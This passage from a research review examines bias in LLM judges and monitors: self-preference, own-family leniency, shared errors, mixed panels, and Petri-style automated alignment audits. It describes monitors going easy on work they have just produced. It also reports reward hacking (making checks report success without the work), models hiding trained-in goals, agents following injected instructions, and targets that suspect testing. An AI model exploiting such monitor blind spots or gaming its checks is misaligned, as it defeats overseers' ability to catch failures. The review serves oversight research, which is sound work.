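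Small changes of wording help, but removing all differences in style made the problem worse. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge, self-recognition and harmful self-preference both went up. Without style to go by, the judge seems to have chosen the answer whose content it agreed with.

They also tested the two cues against each other by pairing the other model's correct choice with an explanation in the judge's style, and the judge's wrong choice with the other model's explanation. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct choice when its explanation was in their own words, so style could outweigh their original opinion. The two weaker models became less likely to pick it.

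Predictable wording could explain part of these results even if judges don't recognize their own output, because replacing a word with a synonym also makes the sentence less probable to the judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), removes the models' own wording from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements, such as an event or a setting, from a fixed list of 200 sentences written by someone else. Each model repeated the task 30 times. Their choices still differed enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

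All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But most of the other judges also gave high scores to Kimi's selections. In a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores reduced this average to 0.003 points.

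Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity theory, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This is weak evidence against the version of the theory about predictable wording, since the wording was equally unfamiliar to every judge. Some judges probably favored their own selections while others marked them down, even though the effect averaged zero. When the researchers let the effect vary by judge, it had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points.

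### The judge's place in the conversation

All these experiments gave the judge one or two texts as material to assess. In practice, developers often have an agent finish a task and then ask it in the same conversation whether the result is correct or safe, so the work appears as something the model has just said.

One group of researchers had models rate the same work when it appeared as their own output and when a fresh prompt presented it for review. The tests covered fixes for software bugs, actions on a simulated computer, and scenarios in which an assistant could leak confidential documents. Models rated the work more favorably when it appeared as their own output, and the effect was strongest when they had actually produced it.

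In one of the coding tests, the judge separated correct from incorrect code with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 when the code came from elsewhere, but 0.89 when the judge had just written it. On the computer tasks, a model sometimes rated an action's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh prompt but 0 when the action appeared as its own. Such reversals were rare but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction.

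Judges gave similar ratings whether the prompt said "you wrote this", named another model as the author or gave no author. Without any of these cues, the models were hardly more lenient toward their own code than toward other models' code. Ratings depended instead on where the work appeared in the conversation. Similarly, Kocielnik and colleagues found that a questionnaire earlier in a conversation influenced what models did later.

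Developers usually test a monitor, a model that watches an agent for mistakes or misconduct, on stored actions from other models, where this bias is weak or absent. A monitor could therefore score almost perfectly in the test but do clearly worse when the developer deploys it to review work it has just produced itself.

### When labels do matter

Authorship labels have had large effects in other experiments. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then voted for the best post for each title when the posts carried their true authors' names, false names or no names.

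| Label on the judge's own posts | Claude picks its own | Gemini picks its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Its own name | 60.0% | 11.3% |
| The other's name | 18.5% | 51.4% |

Labeling a post "Claude" helped it and labeling it "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was voting on its own post. The judges seem to be responding to reputation rather than favoring their own output, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that models credit good writing to Claude and GPT. Labels changed ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12 points. With only 30 posts, the exact percentages mean little, but swings of 30 or 40 points are hard to dismiss.

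A judge that sees its own name is therefore told both that the text is its own and that a model with a certain reputation wrote it. In August 2026, Chae and colleagues separated these two pieces of information by using labels without names. They formed 40 pairs for each judge from the earlier selections of story elements, using some selections more than once. Each pair matched one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had given about the same score when it didn't know the source. The judge then scored both selections in each pair under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model".

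The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale, while who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labeled as someone else's.

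The researchers repeated the test with research proposals scored from 1 to 10 and found a smaller overall effect of 0.20 points. The "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12 points. The judges may have applied a stereotype of models as imaginative but impractical, though the experiment can't show this.

These results can be reconciled with the coding tests. A study designed to detect larger effects could easily describe a shift of 0.20 points on a 10-point scale as "similar scores." The tasks also differ. Labels probably matter most when the judge has little other evidence, and they have less room to influence a judgment of whether code works than one of whether a story idea is original.

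### How large the effect is in 2026

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good estimate of how much recent judges favor their own output in realistic use. The researchers cut off records of deployed agents just before the agent did something undesirable, such as repeating a failed command without reading the error message. Nine models then supplied the next step, and three judges scored each response from 0 to 5. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were among the nine models.

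For each response, the researchers subtracted the average of the other two judges' scores from the judge's score. They then compared these differences for the judge's own responses with those for all other responses.

| Judge | Own responses, compared with the other judges | Other models' responses, compared with the other judges | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.16 | −0.38 | +0.22 |
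| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter than the other judges with every model, but less so with itself. This difference of 0.22 points is statistically clear, based on 3,945 of its own responses. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no self-preference. Removing each model's own judge from the panel left Claude in first place and GPT in fifth.

This method doesn't control for shared opinions. If GPT-5.6 Sol has its own view of the right next step, it will act on that view as an agent and reward it as a judge, and the other two judges may or may not be right to disagree. In this case, absolute scores also depend more on which model is the judge than on whether it is grading itself. On a sample that people also scored, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average score of 2.02 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 2.90, a gap four times as large as the effect of self-grading.

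The research group Epoch AI got a less reassuring result in November 2026, when it compared models' work with people's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six recent models that did tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

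Models that prefer their own output to human work aren't necessarily showing self-preference in the strict sense. They might have preferred any model's output to the human version, or they may have been unable to see what made the human work better. Whatever the reason, a model's opinion that its work is good enough is weak evidence for someone who delegates work to it.

### Reducing self-preference

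The easiest precaution is to have the judge review work in a fresh conversation, without any sign of who wrote it. This removes the effects of the judge's place in the conversation and of authorship labels, the two effects with the clearest evidence in recent models. It takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, because the judge has to read the material again.

Changing the text has mixed results. Replacing a few words helps, but the paraphrasing experiment shows that a thorough rewrite can leave the judge choosing based on opinion. The effect also depends on who rewrites the text and how. In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same lively style, and the DBG score of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Some of the original 18.7 points may have been guesswork.

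Having the judge reason before it decides is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it conflicts. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that shorter step-by-step reasoning helped some judges compared with their baseline but made Qwen models more biased. More reasoning didn't consistently help with self-attribution either.

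Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, instead of giving one overall verdict. This change, which requires only a different prompt, reduced their measure of self-preference by 31.5% on average. They suggest that judges rely less on a general impression when the questions are narrower.

None of these remedies can stop a judge from preferring answers it believes are correct, and an evaluator wouldn't want them to. An evaluator can use a judge that is likely to make different mistakes, after testing the candidates with the matched-wrong-answer baseline. Uncorrected figures can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates of self-preference among eleven judges before Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline, and the highest afterwards.

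## Judges that favor their own model family

An evaluator can rule out self-preference by never letting a judge score its own output. But the judge may still show family preference, which means favoring other models from the same developer, such as smaller or older ones.

As with self-preference, researchers have to separate favor from quality. One way is to see how judges from other families rate the same answers.

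### Comparing judges on the same answers

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts from public chatbot benchmarks. A judge from each family then compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, but no judge scored its own text. This produced 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

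An answer earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. The average of these scores is the support P(j, c) that judge family j gives to candidate family c. The researchers split it into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here μ is the overall mean, a(j) is the judge's general generosity, and b(c) is the candidate's strength as rated by the judges as a group. The interaction γ(j, c) is the remainder, which is specific to that judge and candidate. Family preference is a positive interaction between a judge and a candidate from the same family. Each comparison is worth exactly one point in total, so every judge gives the same average score, which makes μ 0.5 and a(j) zero.

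The obvious way to look for bias is to read along a judge's row and compare its support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. In the notation above, this difference equals

4/3 × (b + γ)

so it contains the candidate's strength as well as the judge's favor. Across the four families, the row scores correlated at 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, so they mostly measured which family wrote the best answers.

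Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' scores for the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average, a difference of 0.076. This difference equals 4/3 × γ, because the candidate's strength is the same for every judge and cancels out. The missing 0.084 comes from Qwen's strength as a candidate. All four judges together gave its answers 0.563, which is 0.063 above the mean, and 4/3 of 0.063 is 0.084.

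| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Extra support | Score from the row method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.06 |

Llama's figures differ by 0.001 because of rounding. The Yi judge favors its own family as much as the Qwen judge does, but the row method makes it look unbiased because Yi's answers were the weakest.

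The extra support averaged 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4, and was statistically significant for all four families. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 ways of running the analysis.

The extra support could still reflect real merit that only the related judge notices. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and the researchers added their verdicts on 248 of these to a statistical model of the judges' choices. If quality explained the favor, the coefficient for "same family" should have shrunk, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. This rules out a large quality difference more convincingly than a small one, because the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48).

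Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. On average, judges assigned the words of same-family answers about twice the probability they assigned the words of other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Being from the judge's family raised an answer's odds of being preferred by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Shared training could make a same-family answer both more predictable to the judge and closer to what the judge rates highly.

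The judges also named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random variation alone would cause reversals in at most half of pairs, so the Gemma judge must often have chosen an answer because of its position. Reversed pairs count as ties, which cancels the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs.

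A second run with the smaller model of each family as judge produced nearly the same extra support, 6.6 points. This replication may be less independent than it seems, because if the larger judges in the main run never read their own text, the smaller models presumably wrote the answers. The second run would then have measured the judges' preference for their own answers.

This favoritism can change results. The researchers compared a balanced reference panel, with one judge from each family, with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The winner differed in 18.5% of comparisons, but some of those differences had nothing to do with family. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, largely because of its position bias.

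### Why some families show no bias

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores as the measure of quality. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and trained annotators scored all 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the answers too. The researchers modeled each judge's score as

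judge's score = α + δ + β × (human score) + σ × (own answer) + λ × (sibling's answer) + η + error

where α is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how closely the judge follows the human scores, and η adjusts for the quality being scored. The own-answer and sibling terms are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise, so σ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference.

Claude and GPT judges gave other models in their own family higher scores than the human scores justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet too high. The biases were small, with self-preference around 0.02. But most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so a shift of that size could change a ranking.

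Unlike the column comparison, this design accounts for a target's strength only through the human score. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low (average alpha 0.28), so their scores probably miss some real differences in quality. A judge whose scores reflected those differences would appear to favor a strong family and disfavor a weak one. However, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the Claude and GPT biases remained both when they removed the two weakest models and when they replaced the human scores with scores from a left-out model family.

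The two studies are more consistent than they appear from their headline findings. Llama showed the smallest preference for its own family in the first study and none in the second. Pairwise comparison also magnifies small preferences, because a judge that finds two answers almost equally good still has to choose one, whereas a judge that assigns scores can give both the top score.

Judges from the same family can favor their own family's models on one task and disfavor them on another. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges on the same candidates, as Awuni and colleagues did, and reports that a Qwen judge gave its family's feedback a win rate 2.78 points lower than the other judges did. Family preference therefore depends on the judge and the task, so an evaluator can't rely on a single result for "Qwen" or "Claude" in general.

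### Judges that share the target's mistakes

Family may matter mainly because siblings are similar, in which case a judge should also favor similar models from other developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It expresses how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

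CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. If model 1 gives option o a probability of p₁(o) and model 2 gives it p₂(o), the probability of a match on one question is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options. The expected agreement c_exp assumes that the models are independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

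c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

Here p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options per question, assuming it is the same for all questions.

Suppose two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Independent models would agree on about 41% of the questions (0.36 + 0.16/3). If these two agree on 65%, their CAPA is about 0.40, which is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41). A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, unlike measures that only record whether each model was right.

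The researchers used 8,707 questions from a hard exam benchmark. They calculated the similarity between models from multiple-choice answers, then had 39 models answer the same questions in free text. Nine judges marked each free-text answer right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge tended to mark a larger share of answers right for models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84.

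Some of that correlation comes from accuracy, because strong judges are more similar to strong models. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were lower but still significant, between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%).

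A judge can favor models that share its errors without recognizing their output or preferring it for its own sake. If the judge mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, it will mark that answer right, which most often benefits models that make the same mistake. Family is then only a rough guide to which models share the judge's errors. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

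The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern among judges from 2026.

### Own-family leniency in safety scores

Judges in the studies so far mostly scored general quality or correctness. For safety traits, the reported effects range from none to a fifth of the scale, with the largest in mental health.

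In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models write 3,000 replies in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. One judge from each family scored every reply from 0 to 5 for psychological safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave replies from its own family an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same replies an average of 3.16. The researchers report a self-preference of 0.99 points (calculated before rounding) and describe the GPT and Claude judges as slightly self-critical.

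However, Gemini was lenient toward every family's replies. Each family wrote 1,000 of the replies, so the published averages also show how each judge treated replies from the other families.

| Judge | Average score it gave | Gap from the other judges, own family's replies | Gap from the other judges, other families' replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
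| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.05 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

More than half of Gemini's 0.99 points comes from general leniency. Claude, which seemed self-critical, was much harsher on other families' replies than on its own family's. After the correction for general leniency, Claude shows a larger own-family advantage than Gemini.

That doesn't make Claude the more biased judge, because the low average it gave Gemini's replies, 2.68, may have been accurate. All three judges agreed poorly with a psychologist who scored a sample of the replies for empathy, but Claude agreed most closely. Gemini's leniency is also dangerous when the reply comes from another model family. It gave full marks for crisis handling to a Claude model's reply that failed to escalate when a user had the means of self-harm at hand.

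Afrasyab (2026) made this kind of correction explicitly in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. Replies counted as safe if they acknowledged the missing information or asked for it, and unsafe if they answered confidently anyway. The same four models then judged all the replies.

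GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 was about 5 points more generous than the other judges toward the other three models, and subtracting this leaves a gap of 11 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged other models more strictly than the other judges did, so the same correction raised its gap from 5 points to 11.

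With 50 conversations, the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. For all four models together, Afrasyab compared the true pairing of judges and models with the 23 other possible pairings. The true pairing had the strongest effect, which gives p = 0.04, the lowest value this test can produce. Each judge was the same model that had written the replies, so the result cannot separate self-preference from family preference.

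The effect was much smaller in a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a file or web page for an agent to find. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had judges from three model families decide whether agents had acted on such instructions in 2,996 trajectories. GPT-4o mini flagged GPT agents 1.0 percentage point less often than the other judges did, and all other agents 1.5 points more often. It was therefore 2.4 points more lenient toward its own family, calculated from unrounded figures. Attack success rates in the main results ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models, so this leniency could only reorder models that were already close.

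Two studies found no general pattern of judges favoring their own model family. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examines whether models play down controversies about the companies that made them, and it also tests whether the judges did so. Its estimates of this bias in the judges for seven companies are between −0.005 and +0.016, and none is statistically significant.

The other study, *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), measured sycophancy in models that reason about images. Three judges labeled the same 5,327 responses. After subtracting each judge's overall strictness and each target's overall rate of sycophancy, the researchers found that the GPT judge was 4.3 points more lenient toward its own family, the Claude judge was 7.7 points harsher, and the Gemini judge was neutral. Across all judges, whether the judge and target were from the same family changed the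 odds of a sycophancy label by a factor of only 1.02 (p = 0.47).

The 4.3 and 7.7 points may reflect the Gemini judge's behavior more than that of the other two. Gemini called GPT's reasoning sycophantic in 70.1% of cases, while the other two judges averaged 42.5%, and Claude's in 31.1%, while they averaged 46.0%. The remainders for each target must add up to zero across the judges, so with only three judges, one outlier can make the others look biased. For example, if one judge is unusually easy on Claude, the other two, including Claude itself, will look harsh on it.

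### Why the sizes differ

Much of the spread comes from how researchers calculate the effect. The 0.99 points in the psychological safety study include general leniency, while the 11 points in the medical study do not. The two studies also use different scales. Gemini's corrected 0.43 points are about 9% of the scale, which is close to the medical result.

A judge's own preferences may also have more influence when the definition of a trait leaves more to interpretation. In the prompt-injection test, judges could look for a specific action, such as a command that sent a file to an attacker, and pairs of judges agreed with a kappa of about 0.8. Agreement in the medical study was 0.65. In the psychological safety study, the three judges' alpha was 0.40 for the overall score and 0.24 for empathy, but 0.80 for the simpler question of whether a crisis was present. This comparison is suggestive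 at best because it covers only three studies, which used different models.

### Leaving out the related judge

The most direct precaution is to choose a judge from a family with no model among the targets. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in conflict, uses Claude as the judge for this reason. The same judge scores every target, so general leniency affects them all alike. When a judge from another family rescored all the responses, the rankings were consistent.

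This becomes impractical when the targets include every major family, so some evaluators drop only the related judge for each target. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 gave overconfident answers 14% of the time according to its own judgments and 30% of the time according to the other three judges. Excluding its own judgments moved it from second-best to nearly the worst.

The jump from 14% to 30% overstates the effect of excluding GPT-5.5 from judging itself, because averaging all four judges, including GPT-5.5, already gives about 26%. The main mistake was using GPT-5.5 as its own only judge. The ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab removed. However, dropping a different judge for each target means that some targets face stricter panels than others, so Afrasyab treats these figures as a check on the ranking and not as corrected scores.

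Excluding judges from the target's family also misses judges that resemble the target for other reasons, such as having been trained on its outputs. An evaluator could measure similarity with CAPA before choosing a judge. However, CAPA needs questions with fixed options, and no equally good measure exists yet for free text.

If people have scored some of the outputs, an evaluator can keep a judge from the same model family and subtract its estimated bias, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. They found that self-preference depended on which quality was being scored, so an estimate for helpfulness may not apply to factual accuracy.

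### Mixed panels

A panel of judges from several families reduces each judge's influence. If one of four judges gives models from its own family an extra 6.7 points, the panel's average score for those models rises by about 1.7 points. When every target has one judge from its own family on the panel, these advantages partly cancel out. A new developer's model may have no such judge, which could put it at a slight disadvantage against established developers' models.

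Panels can also improve accuracy. In the prompt-injection study, three human annotators checked a sample of trajectories, and the majority vote of the three judges matched the annotators' consensus with a kappa of 0.92. GPT-4o mini alone reached only 0.53 and missed 40% of the cases in which the annotators found that the agent had complied. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary trajectories, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the judges disagreed.

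That study asked about a visible action, and its judges made partly different mistakes. A panel gains little when its judges make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the standard. The errors of any two judges correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the figure above 2.6.

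The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Methods that gave some judges more weight recovered at most 11% of such shortfalls, even with access to the correct answers. The best single judge matched the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But an evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best, and a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

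Averaging judges' scores works particularly badly when one judge's errors all run in the same direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 5.4% of replies for failing to keep safe boundaries with the user, compared with 28.6% for the GPT judge and 19.5% for Claude. An equal-weight average raises the scores of many replies that the other two judges flagged. Keeman and Keeman gave the judges different weights for each trait, based partly on one psychologist's ratings. The weights depend heavily on that psychologist, but they can reduce the influence of a judge that rarely flags failures.

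A second judge can also review the first one's verdict instead of casting a separate vote. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tests this on questions with a misleading appeal to authority. Qwen2.5-72B judged 66.5% of them correctly alone and 74.0% with a reviewer from its own family. GPT-4o, a reviewer from another family, did better on three of the study's four kinds of misleading cue. The best outside reviewer depends on the error it has to catch, so choosing one from a different family doesn't guarantee a better result.

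The rule for combining judges' verdicts also affects the result. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) keeps the lower of two judges' scores for each example, so that neither judge can raise a result alone. Afrasyab tested similar rules against the verdicts of two independent clinicians. When two of the four judges were enough to approve a reply, the panel approved 16 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. Requiring all four cut this to 8, close to the 9 for Grok 4.3, the strictest single judge.

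The clinicians sometimes rejected replies that all four judges had approved. The judges unanimously approved 31 of the 50 replies that the clinicians checked. The stricter clinician agreed with 74% of those approvals and the other with 84%. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the 50 replies, so part of the gap between judges and clinicians is ordinary disagreement between experts.

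## What peer assessment adds to oversight

How much a judge's errors matter depends on how people use its verdicts. If a person reads every transcript the judge flags, a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, but a missed failure can lead to the release of an unsafe model if nobody reads the transcripts. Overseers could give a peer model at least five jobs, and the most harmful kind of error differs between them.

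| Job | Most damaging error |
|---|---|
| Sorting transcripts for people to read | Leaving harmful transcripts unflagged |
| Finding rare harmful behavior | Never creating the situation that triggers it |
| Ranking models | Judging one model's outputs more leniently than another's |
| Noticing change between versions | Error rates that change along with the version |
| Vouching that a model is safe | Failing to recognize a whole kind of harm |

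### Sorting transcripts for people to read

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain harmful behavior, and that a judge catches 80% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 8 of the 10 harmful transcripts and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only 8 of its roughly 58 flags, or about 14%, will be correct.

The share of transcripts flagged, 5.8%, greatly overstates the true rate of 1%, but the flags are still very useful for choosing which transcripts to read. A person can find 8 of the 10 harmful transcripts by reading the 58 that were flagged, whereas 58 picked at random would contain fewer than one harmful transcript on average.

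The two missed transcripts are among the 942 that the judge didn't flag. Someone reading those in random order would have to read about 314 on average to find the first. Evaluators can therefore learn a judge's false-alarm rate by reading only the transcripts it flags, but they have to read far more to learn what it misses.

The rarer the behavior, the larger the share of flags that are false. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, the same judge will raise about 50,000 flags in a million transcripts, and only 80 will be correct. If a second, equally accurate judge with independent errors reviewed the flagged transcripts in the first example, it would keep about 9 of the 58 flags, and 6 of those would be correct. But judges share many of their errors, so a real second pass would probably remove fewer false alarms.

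A catch rate of 80% may also be optimistic. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge whether coding agents' patches resolved real software issues, and compared their verdicts with the results of each project's tests. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught only about 34% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol caught about 60%. The tests may have been wrong in some cases. GPT-5.5, which saw the maintainers' solution, disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most judges had accepted. But adjusting for such disputes lowered the judges' average error rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

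Language models are flawed judges of other models, but without them most transcripts would realistically go unread. *Petri*, which introduced a widely used auditing tool, argues that the volume and complexity of possible behaviors far exceed what researchers can test by hand. This is a convincing argument for using model judges as long as people read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest.

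### Automated audits with Petri

Sorting can only find behavior that is already in the transcripts. Some harmful acts are so rare in ordinary use that evaluators have to create situations that make them more likely. In an automated audit, one model stages such situations for the target and another scores the resulting transcripts. Anthropic released the open-source tool Petri for this purpose in October 2025. An audit goes as follows:

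1. An evaluator writes a seed instruction, a short description of the behavior or situation to explore.
2. A language model called the auditor invents a user and a setting, and writes the target's standing instructions.
3. The auditor talks with the target over many turns. It plays the user and makes up the output of any software tools that the target tries to use. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach.
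4. A judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy, with a written justification for each score.

The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seed instructions. The auditor can try again, which helps it find failures but also means the scores don't estimate how often the target would misbehave in ordinary use.

Developers publish results from these audits in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 362 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as auditors, then averaged the scores given by three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Only one of the judges was a Claude model.

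*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an auditing agent developed for the Claude 4 assessment found seven of ten behaviors that researchers had implanted in test models. A second agent succeeded in 42% of its attempts to uncover a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret. Auditors and the models they test have both become much more capable since then.

There is less evidence on how well the judges' scores match human readings. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labeled 65 Petri transcripts by hand to choose a judge for detecting when a target suspected it was being tested. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all dimensions at once. They chose transcripts that had already been flagged for this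 suspicion, so the comparison provides little information about cases that judges miss. For misbehavior, they kept the default judge because its overall score summarizes the separate dimensions.

### How the auditor's context changes the findings

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., October 2026) tested whether an audit's findings depend on the materials available to the auditor. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two coding agents, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. Some auditors could browse an open-source codebase for inspiration. Others could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced that benchmark. Three judges from other model families scored each audit, and the researchers averaged their scores.

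The table shows the results for reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Each figure is the average score from about 20 audits, on the 10-point scale.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
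| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 looks almost free of reward hacking in one cell of the table and extremely prone to it in another, although the model did not change between the two audits.

The auditors with the high scores in the last column received the target's transcripts, but auditors that received only the abstract achieved most of the same increase. The abstract describes programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so the auditors probably learned an effective kind of scenario rather than anything about the target. When Slater and colleagues used another team's seed instructions for reward hacking, the transcripts made no clear difference to their judges' scores.

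The codebase lowered the scores of both targets when Grok 4.5 was the auditor. It may have limited what the auditor came up with, or the targets may have taken the work more seriously because the setting was more realistic. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

How the targets rank can also depend on the material the auditor is given. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4. When the auditor had the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok scored 5.0, although that difference is within the margin of error.

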